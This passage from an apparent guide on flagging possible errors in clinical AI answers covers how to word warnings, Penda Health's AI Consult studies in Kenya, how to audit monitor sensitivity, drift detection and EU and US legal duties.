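Now suppose that the monitor compares doses with the hospital's reference, and that the reference covers this case and gives the same range as the investigators' literature review. The child weighs 10 kg, so the AI's dose is 32 to 40 mg per kilogram a day. The reference range is 80 to 120. The warning can then read:

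> **Do not order this dose yet. It may be too low.**
> AI answer: 320–400 mg a day (32–40 mg/kg).
> Hospital reference for a child on continuous dialysis: 800–1,200 mg a day (80–120 mg/kg).
> Too little meropenem may fail to control the infection.
> Confirm the weight (10 kg) and the dialysis settings, then open the reference or call the on-call pharmacist.
> This check covers the daily dose only.

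The first line gives the action and the direction of the possible error. The next two put both doses in the same units, so the doctor can see the difference without arithmetic. The warning then states the possible harm, to help the doctor decide how urgently to check. It also prompts the doctor for the facts that could explain the difference. The reference and the pharmacist's number should each be one click away. The last line keeps the doctor from assuming that the monitor also checked the dosing interval or the choice of drug.

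A warning in this form uses the words "may be too low" because the reference could be wrong for this patient, or the child's dialysis could be unusual. A hospital whose policy is to withhold doubtful doses can drop the line with the AI's figure and keep the rest.

The hospital can't write this warning if its only monitor is a probe, which produces a score and no reason. Inventing a reason would be worse than giving none. An honest version for a probe would be:

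> **Do not use the dose in this answer until you have checked it.**
> The monitor rates this answer more likely than most to be wrong but cannot identify which part.
> About one in three flagged answers is wrong.
> Open the meropenem reference or call the on-call pharmacist.

The warning should distinguish between a source check that finds no matching entry and one that finds a conflict. A doctor who reads "The hospital reference has no meropenem dose for a child on continuous dialysis" knows not to spend ten minutes searching the reference. The next line should give the pharmacist's phone number.

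## What happened when AI flags went live in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has shown AI flags to working clinicians and measured how they responded. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes and decisions that clinicians enter in a patient's record. Because the flags concern the clinician's work rather than an AI's answer, the results provide evidence about how people respond to AI flags, but not about how well a monitor detects errors in AI answers or how doctors treat a flag on an answer they have just asked for.

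Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and then diagnose and prescribe independently.

### From a button to an automatic check

The first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians used the tool for difficult cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes in decisions they were confident about.

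In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians using that version had clicked the button. The clinicians changed nothing in 62% of these visits. They acted on 58% of the AI's harmful recommendations (67 of 115) but only 22% of its beneficial ones.

The 58% may overstate the AI's influence. The researchers re-examined the 37 recommendations with the most serious safety concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician who kept that treatment may not have been persuaded by the AI.

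### How the three colours work

The second version, introduced in January 2025, needs no click. Whenever a clinician finishes a key field in the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

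| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged after acknowledging a red alert. Penda reserved interruptions for red alerts because it wanted them only when harm was likely or severe, and it expected most red alerts to be right. Penda controls how often each colour appears by defining it in the model's instructions and giving examples, rather than by setting a numerical threshold of the kind described earlier.

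The green tick meant clinicians no longer had to wait in case an alert was still on its way. But the physicians who later rated a sample of visits found many errors where a green tick had appeared.

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The flag colours ranked visits correctly by error rate, but a third of visits with a green tick for treatment had a treatment error. The colours did not help identify errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in 29% to 33% of visits for every colour.

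### Faults found in testing and live use

Penda first considered running the check only when a clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore ran the check each time the clinician left a field.

The new timing created a loop. Sometimes a red alert about an earlier step appeared while the clinician was still typing. Acknowledging it triggered a check of the half-written notes, which could produce another red alert. Engineers stopped the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

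GPT-4o also raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to meet them all, so Penda relaxed the standard. Penda still used red alerts for missing vital signs, which clinicians need to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a similar problem with alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take. A more capable model could have made the same mistake if nobody had told it how the clinics worked.

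The delays became apparent only in live use, when Penda's staff watched clinicians at every clinic and saw that advice was arriving too late, partly because so many were calling the model at once. Engineers reworked the software and brought the average response time below three seconds. Faster responses couldn't help clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

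Clinicians could rate each response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs down fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% afterwards, although clinicians rated only one response in eight. Some false alarms remained. One clinician complained of red alerts about injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

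### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579, probably because two digits were swapped. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

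From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (plausible range 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with what the panel judged to be a treatment error fell from about 57% to 50%.

The physicians rated notes without seeing the patients. Notes were longer in the group with the tool, at about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and physicians may rate the same care higher when the note is fuller. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement beyond chance on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

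Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

OpenAI funded the study, employed several of the researchers, selected the physicians on the panel, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The raters did not know which group they were rating, which protected their ratings from bias, but bias could still have affected the choice of what to analyse and emphasise.

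### The "left in red" rate

To find out whether clinicians were acting on red alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check of any category was still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. If a clinician fixes the problem, the next check will usually return yellow or green. A high rate can mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed.

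The tool also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, to measure how often problems remained when nobody saw a warning. At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference at that point.

Penda then began a campaign to get clinicians to respond. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached others every week, and training sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Clinicians also saw their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

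The reduction in treatment errors was also larger after the campaign started, at 13% compared with 4% in the first month (with a plausible range from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction). Coaching probably contributed, but Penda had also spent the first month fixing the slow responses and revising the instructions, so the study can't separate the effects.

The measure also has a weakness, because a clinician can turn a red alert green by treating the patient differently or just by writing more in the note. Once managers rank clinicians by the rate, some will learn to write whatever turns the alert green. Encouragingly, the share of visits in which the first check of any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the tool group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. But clinicians in the tool group may have learned to avoid mistakes, to document more fully, or both.

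A hospital that flags possible errors in AI answers could track a similar figure, the share of flagged answers that clinicians used without changing or checking them. It should use this figure to find out why clinicians aren't responding to the flags, and be careful about making it a target.

Penda's safety reports show why it also matters to record whether an alert reached anyone. Two of the 12 reports during the study concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult in the comparison group who had chest pain. The tool had logged several red alerts for this patient, but it did not show alerts to clinicians in that group. The other was an infant in the tool group who had vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. This was early in the rollout,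 when red alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not yet track acknowledgements.

### The randomised trial

The stronger test was a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial, and that two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

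The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patient's group decided which events counted as treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, plausible range 0.55 to 1.08). That range is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant, but omitted that the raw failure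 rate was slightly higher with the tool.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The two groups' patients were split unevenly between clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the trial's patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without the tool and 1,088 saw one with it. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure for other reasons, such as more serious illness, the tool group could have more failures even if the tool helped.

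The next table combines the real patient numbers from these two clinics with invented failure rates, in which the tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic.

| Clinic | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1.0% of 585 patients | 0.8% of 90 patients |
| Zimmerman | 4.0% of 401 patients | 3.2% of 1,088 patients |
| Both together | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The combined rate is higher with the tool because most patients seen with the tool came from the clinic with more failures. The trial's statistical model avoids this distortion by comparing officers within the same clinic, and it also allows for differences between individual officers. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect, and Agweyu and colleagues had planned to analyze the trial this way. But the adjustment reverses the direction of the result, which is a reason for caution because the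 conclusion then depends more on the model being right.

Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. That count overstates the support, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average and few clinics had enough failures to give an informative estimate on their own.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the AI's advice, whether the clinician had followed it, and whether that decision was clinically justified.

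| Question | Panel's judgement | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely | 49.4% |
| | Mostly | 42.4% |
| | Neutral | 4.0% |
| | Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| | Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully | 19.5% |
| | Partly | 57.3% |
| | Not at all | 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's decision justified? | Yes | 28.4% |
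| | No | 71.6% |

About 92% of the advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only 195 of 1,000 cases. In the other 805, they followed it partly or not at all. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if these included all 195 cases in which clinicians fully followed the advice, at least 521 of the 805 departures (about 65%) were unjustified. In many of the studies of medication alerts, by contrast, reviewers found most overrides appropriate.

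The 92% reflects the panel's rating of the advice, not whether each red alert identified an error serious enough to justify an interruption, so it is not the alerts' positive predictive value. For example, advice to record a missing temperature is safe and appropriate even if the patient's treatment was already right. The review also covered only red alerts, so it can't show how many serious problems the tool missed.

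The "partly" category is too broad to be very informative. It covers both a clinician who stopped a dangerous drug but skipped a suggested test and one who ordered the test but kept the drug, although only the first did the important thing. The panel may also have been inclined to side with the AI, since it had already judged most of the advice to be good when it considered the clinician's decision.

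### Why good advice had no detectable effect on patients

Partial adherence alone could have kept the trial from finding an effect. Suppose every treatment failure followed a visit with a red alert, fully following the advice always prevented the failure, and partly following it did so half the time. The tool would then prevent about 48% of failures: 19.5% through full adherence, plus half of the 57.3% with partial adherence. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 50% reduction, from 2% to 1%. If only half of the failures followed a red alert and the advice worked half as well, the reduction would be 12%, far too small for this trial to detect.

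Clinicians might have followed more of the advice with encouragement. In the earlier study, Penda coached and ranked clinicians, and the left-in-red rate halved. The trial added no incentives, so it did not test alerts combined with an active campaign. This was reasonable because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to know what the tool does in routine care.

The earlier rollout had also ended only four days before the trial began enrolling patients. Some officers in the control group had probably used the tool recently and kept habits from it. Officers in both groups also worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned. Either effect would make the groups more alike and the tool look less useful.

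Treatment failures were also rare. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% would take well over 30,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that high standards at Penda left less room for improvement. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an older rule-based system had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But in the earlier study, physicians found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The explanation and the finding can both be true if most of those errors do little harm within two weeks. Many people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the treatment, so a tool could prevent many errors without preventing many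 treatment failures.

Fourteen days is also too short to reveal some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led Njeri to listen to his heart and refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital defect. Had the defect been missed, the boy's cold might well have cleared up within two weeks anyway, and his visit would have counted as a success.

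In some cases, better care could have been recorded as treatment failure. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. If an alert stops an unnecessary antibiotic, a disappointed patient may be more likely to seek further care, and a return visit with lingering symptoms counts as a treatment failure.

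A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The trial's panel judged both diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in several measures of care, such as correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever or treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of those comparisons used small samples.

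Evidence from Nigeria makes this explanation more plausible. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each patient, then revise it after feedback from a language model. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Neither group knew which plans had used the AI. Laboratory tests showed that the revised plans included fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

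The Nigerian workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The model gave feedback on every patient, an average of 3.75 recommendations each, so the result may not apply to red alerts about serious problems. The Kenyan panel judged the AI's advice from written records. If the notes left out something the clinician had seen in the patient, some of the decisions the panel called unjustified may have been right.

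Partial adherence and the rarity of treatment failures are enough to explain why the trial found no clear benefit, so its result doesn't show whether the alerts helped patients. For a hospital adding flags to AI answers, the most useful finding is that the early left-in-red rate was about the same whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. The hospital should budget for coaching and for fixing faults after launch, as well as for the monitor.

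## Audit whether the flags are right

Getting clinicians to act on flags helps only if the flags are right often enough. Tests before launch measure how often they are right on questions the hospital collected for testing. An audit measures this on the answers clinicians received, and the hospital has to repeat the audit because the questions, the model and the clinicians' habits keep changing.

### Why a review of flagged answers hides the misses

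Flagged answers are the easiest to audit because someone is often checking them anyway. Auditing them gives the flags' positive predictive value but not their sensitivity, which also depends on how many wrong answers were not flagged.

Reviewing some unflagged answers as well as flagged ones doesn't help if the hospital simply pools the results. Cronin and Vickers explain why in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008), using an invented cancer-screening programme. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 are found to have cancer. The other 400 people have a normal scan, but 40 of them also have a biopsy, and five are found to have cancer. Among the people who have biopsies, the scan picks up 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

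But the 40 biopsies after a normal scan represent 400 people. Scaling up to everyone screened gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among people with normal ones, so the scan finds only 57% of cancers. This distortion is called verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to have the definitive check than people who test negative.

### Estimate sensitivity from two samples

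Suppose reviewers check a random 200 of the month's 725 flagged answers and a random 400 of its 9,275 unflagged ones.

| | Answers in the month | Answers reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 725 | 200 | 69 (34.5%) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 9,275 | 400 | 11 (2.75%) | 255 |

The estimated sensitivity is 250 / (250 + 255), or about 50%. Pooling the reviewed answers would have given 69 out of 80, or 86%.

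The estimate is much less certain than it looks because each unflagged answer in the sample stands for about 23 others. One more error among the 400 would add 23 to the estimated total. Finding 11 errors in 400 is compatible with a true rate of 1.4% to 4.9%, or 128 to 452 missed errors a month. The sensitivity could therefore be from 36% to 66%, even if the figure of 250 for flagged answers were exact.

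The next table shows what a larger sample would achieve if reviewers kept finding errors at the same rate. The hours are based on two reviewers each spending five minutes per answer.

| Unflagged answers reviewed | Errors found | Plausible range for sensitivity | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11 | 36% to 66% | 67 |
| 1,600 | 44 | 42% to 57% | 267 |
| 4,000 | 110 | 45% to 54% | 667 |

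Halving the uncertainty range requires reviewing four times as many answers. A hospital can spread the reviews over four months, at 400 unflagged answers a month, and combine the results as long as the model, monitor and threshold stay the same.

It can also take more of the sample from answers that scored just below the threshold, where errors are more common. In the running example, the looser threshold would add 1,575 flags, 150 of them on wrong answers. That leaves 7,700 low-scoring answers, 100 of which are wrong. Reviewing 400 answers, 140 from the 1,575 and 260 from the 7,700, and scaling up each group separately would be about as precise as reviewing 500 unflagged answers at random. The gain is modest because errors among the low-scoring answers are still rare.

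A monitor may be missing errors even if an audit finds none. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical-cancer study that reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias. The study found no missed cases among the women who were checked, but a single one would have cut the estimate to 70%. In the running example, an audit of 400 unflagged answers could find no errors even if the monitor missed about 85 a month and had a sensitivity of 75%.

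The calculation also requires reviewers to select answers at random within each group. If they choose unflagged answers because clinicians complained about them, they will find a higher error rate than unflagged answers have overall, and the estimated sensitivity will be too low. Complaints are useful for finding individual errors but should not determine which answers are included in this calculation.

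Flagged and unflagged answers also need the same kind of check. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, using different standards for different groups can bias the results in either direction. A hospital would make this mistake if a pharmacist checked the flagged answers and a computer program checked the rest.

### Decide which answers are wrong

Reviewers should see the clinician's exact question, the relevant patient facts and the AI's original answer. They should not see the score, the flag or what the clinician did, because any of these could sway their judgement. Someone else should remove the warnings and shuffle the 600 answers before handing them over. As in the test before launch, each answer needs two reviewers, and a third if they disagree.

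Small labelling errors matter most in the unflagged group. If reviewers mark 1% of the correct answers there as wrong, they add about four false errors to the 11 real ones, and the estimated sensitivity falls from 50% to 42%.

Written criteria probably reduce such mistakes. In the medication alert studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers judged whether overrides were appropriate using specific criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published data. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.79 to 0.97. The physicians who rated visits at Penda agreed much less, though the tasks differed, so the criteria may explain only part of the gap. A hospital can write similar criteria for common questions, such as how far a dose may depart from the reference before it counts as wrong.

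The Finnish health-record study shows how much expert review can change the results of automatic grading. A program compared the best model's 1,664 answers with reference labels and marked 78 as wrong. An oncologist then reviewed those 78 in random order, with access to the patient records but not the labels.

| Oncologist's judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 |
| Wrong, but unlikely to affect care | 15 |
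| Wrong, and could affect diagnosis, treatment or management | 48 |

So 63 of the 78 answers were actually wrong, which lowers the error rate from 4.7% to 3.8%. A hospital that relied on the program alone would blame its monitor for not flagging some correct answers.

Apart from some answers to reworded questions, the oncologist did not check answers that the program had marked correct, so the review could miss errors among them, just as an audit of only flagged answers would. If even 1% of those 1,586 answers were wrong, there would be about 16 more errors, increasing the 63 by about a quarter.

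Saukkoriipi and colleagues also relied on one person, the oncologist who had written the reference labels. When that oncologist labelled the records again two months later, 12.6% of the labels changed. The researchers dropped those questions, which made the remaining labels more dependable but probably removed some of the hardest questions. A hospital can't drop its hard questions, so it needs the second reviewer.

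A question's wording can also affect whether the model answers it correctly. In 16 cases, the model answered one version of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on another version with the same meaning. So reviewers who see a tidied-up question may be judging an answer to something the clinician didn't ask.

The Finnish study's two grades of error are too coarse for auditing a monitor, because a slightly early follow-up scan and a tenfold overdose could both count as significant. A hospital could use three grades: unlikely to affect care, could change care, and could cause serious harm. Reviewers should grade what the error could have done to this patient, even if someone caught it in time.

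### Compare each override with the answer

Once reviewers have judged the answers, the hospital can compare those judgments with what clinicians did. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for medication alerts in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, assessing whether each alert was appropriate and how the physician responded.

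The table uses the 725 monthly flags from the running example and the assumption from the earlier cost calculation that clinicians replace half of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Clinician replaced the answer | Clinician used the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was wrong | 125 errors caught | 125 errors got through |
| Answer was right | 24 correct answers lost | 451 justified overrides |

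Clinicians override 576 of the 725 flags (79%). Most of those overrides (78%) are justified, but the other 125 let wrong answers through. The override rate alone doesn't distinguish the two, and Penda's "left in red" rate, which counts unresolved alerts, has the same limitation unless someone also checks which alerts were right.

Each cell calls for a different response:

- When an error was caught, reviewers should check that the replacement was right, because a clinician can swap one wrong dose for another.
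- When an error got through, someone should first find out whether the patient needs help. The next step is to ask the clinician whether they saw the flag, understood it and had time to act on it.
- When a correct answer was lost, reviewers should look at what replaced it and whether treatment was delayed. If this happens often, the warning may be too strongly worded.
- Justified overrides are evidence about the monitor, not the clinician. If many concern the same drug or department, the hospital should fix the cause or raise the threshold there.

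The top row gives f, the share of flags on wrong answers that lead to a correction. The bottom row gives only an upper limit for g, the share of flags on correct answers that lead to a worse answer, because some replacements will be just as good. The hospital had to guess both f and g when it first set the threshold, and its estimates are still rough after one audit. If clinicians corrected 35 of the 69 wrong answers in the sample, f could plausibly be from about 38% to 63%.

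The log should also record whether a clinician who kept an answer had checked it first. The reasons clinicians give are a poor guide to this. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. They typed a comment for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those comments were meaningless strings of letters.

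Clinicians who override an alert may still plan to act on it, as they often did with the interaction alerts in Medina. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. In 650 of 742 overrides, clinicians said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. For a flag on an AI answer, the log can record whether the clinician opened the reference or called the pharmacist before using the dose.

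### Read the comments

Most comments that clinicians type when overriding an alert are useless, but a few identify a fault that no count would reveal. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports on researchers who collected 68 cases of malfunctioning alerts. Most were found through ordinary user reports, but five were found in override comments that a student happened to be reading for another purpose.

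*Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) cites an alert that advised insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians kept replying that the patient was already on insulin, and investigators found that the software was overlooking some earlier doses. In another study the paper cites, researchers used a program to pick out important comments and found malfunctions in 26% of alert rules.

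Reading every comment can be a large job. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 comments in a year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 and two physicians summarise the comments on eight alerts, then had five experts rate the summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the physicians' summaries. The experts found no invented content in GPT-4's summaries.

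A completeness score of 3.4 is still middling, and a summary of common reasons could leave out the one comment that identifies a rare fault. A hospital that gets a few dozen comments a week should have a person read them all. It could also replace the usual menu of reasons with one short question, such as "What is wrong with this flag?" Developers would know what to fix from a reply like "your reference is for patients not on dialysis."

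Clinicians' comments can't reveal missing flags, because there is nothing to reply to. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that failures of this kind were particularly difficult to detect. Finding missing flags requires checking unflagged answers.

### Check serious errors and groups of patients separately

Reviewers can use the same two samples to estimate how well the monitor detects serious errors. Suppose they judge that 14 of the 69 wrong flagged answers and 6 of the 11 wrong unflagged ones could have caused serious harm. These scale up to about 51 serious errors with a flag and 139 without, so the monitor's sensitivity is about 27% for serious errors, compared with 50% for all errors. With only six missed serious errors in the sample, the true figure could be from about 15% to 50%, but the result is worrying enough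 to justify a larger sample.

A safety signal can become less reliable as the danger grows. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, which is meant to direct high-risk users to a suicide and crisis helpline. The researchers found that these alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to harm themselves.

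Those alerts respond to what the user writes, not to errors in the AI's answer, so the result doesn't measure how an error monitor would behave. It does show why an audit should compare mild and severe versions of the same problem, because just counting the crisis alerts would not have revealed that they were appearing in the wrong cases.

The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians agreed on how urgent each one was. The researchers then ran each scenario under 16 conditions, for 960 tests in all, changing details such as the patient's race, gender, or insurance coverage. A hospital can test its monitor the same way, by changing one patient detail at a time and checking whether the flag appears or disappears without a clinical reason.

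Real answers need a similar check, and small groups need their own samples. If 5% of questions concern children, a random sample of 400 unflagged answers will include only about 20 for children. Even if all 20 are right, the true error rate for that group could be as high as 17%. Reviewing 200 unflagged answers for children and finding no errors would lower that limit to about 2%.

Specialties need the same treatment, but a hospital that compares 20 departments should expect about one to look unusual by chance. An unusual result is therefore a reason to review more of that department's answers before changing its threshold.

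Clinicians may also respond to the same flag differently for different patients. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, which compared clinicians' responses to alerts by patient race and sex, counted an alert as effective only if the clinician took a substantive action, such as placing an order, and not if they just acknowledged or dismissed it. A hospital could use a similar rule to compare how often clinicians check flagged answers about patients in each group.

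### Detect drift

Monitors can fail without anyone noticing. Wright, Hickman and colleagues found that malfunctions in decision-support systems were widespread and often lasted a long time. Common causes included software upgrades, changes to codes and data fields, and rules that someone had edited or switched off by accident. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations, as well as problems with moving content between computing environments.

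These were rule-based alerts, but a monitor that checks doses against a hospital reference depends on the same codes and fields. If an update renames a drug, the monitor may stop finding a match and stop raising flags. A simple safeguard is to send a planted error, such as a tenfold overdose for an imaginary patient, through the live service every day and confirm that a flag appears.

The planted error shows that the monitor is running, but not how well it works. To measure that, the hospital can keep a fixed set of a few hundred questions and answers that reviewers have labelled, and run the monitor on them every week and after every change. A source check should give the same result each time unless the monitor or the reference has changed.

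A probe's scores can also change on identical text when the answering model changes. The stored answers come from the old model, so they don't include any new kinds of error the updated model makes and can't replace repeating the local test after an update.

Clinicians who learn that the service handles simple questions well may start asking harder ones, which will slowly raise the error rate even if the software doesn't change. A large enough random audit will detect the increase.

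### Keep corrections out of the labels

Labeling the AI's answers by what clinicians did is misleading, because the flag itself affects what clinicians do. A hospital may want to use these labels instead of expert review, which is expensive. It would then count an answer as right if the clinician ordered the AI's dose and wrong if they ordered a different one.

In the running example, clinicians replace 125 flagged wrong answers and 24 flagged correct ones, so 149 flagged answers would count as wrong. If they catch only 5% of the 250 unflagged wrong answers, or about 13, and use all the unflagged correct ones, the monitor would seem to have flagged 149 of 162 errors, a sensitivity of 92% instead of 50%. Its apparent sensitivity would rise further if clinicians read unflagged answers less carefully.

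Training a new monitor on these labels would make the problem worse. The 237 wrong answers that nobody caught would go into the training data as correct, so the monitor would learn to give such answers low scores.

If a retry or correction replaces a flagged answer with a better one and the service logs only the new version, reviewers will conclude that the flag was false. The log should keep the first answer, every later version and the final order as separate entries, and reviewers should label the first answer.

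Wrong answers can also get into the monitor's sources. If a doctor copies an AI-generated dose into a patient's notes, the service may retrieve those notes later and treat them as independent support for the same dose. Marking AI-generated text in the record would let the source check ignore it.

### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

Most of the duties that bear on these audits don't yet apply, or apply only to certain products.

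| Rule | Who has to comply | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Human oversight, monitoring, incident reports and logs | Law, but will not apply before December 2027 |
| US medical-device rules | Makers of software that counts as a device | Device requirements before and after sale | In force, with exclusions for some decision support |
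| US health IT certification | Developers of certified health-record software | Information about the predictive tools they supply | In force in January 2026; a proposal would remove much of it |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation such as a hospital to assign oversight of any high-risk system it uses to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise.

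The duty to keep logs covers only those under the hospital's control, which is another reason to secure the vendor's logs by contract. Six months is short for an audit that compares this year's model with last year's, so a hospital may want to keep logs longer if privacy law allows.

Article 26 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public hospital should therefore find out whether it counts as a public authority.

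AI in a medical device is high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either the device itself or one of its safety components. The amendment defines a safety component partly by whether it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health. An error monitor appears to fit this definition, so a vendor should get legal advice on the monitor as well as the answering model.

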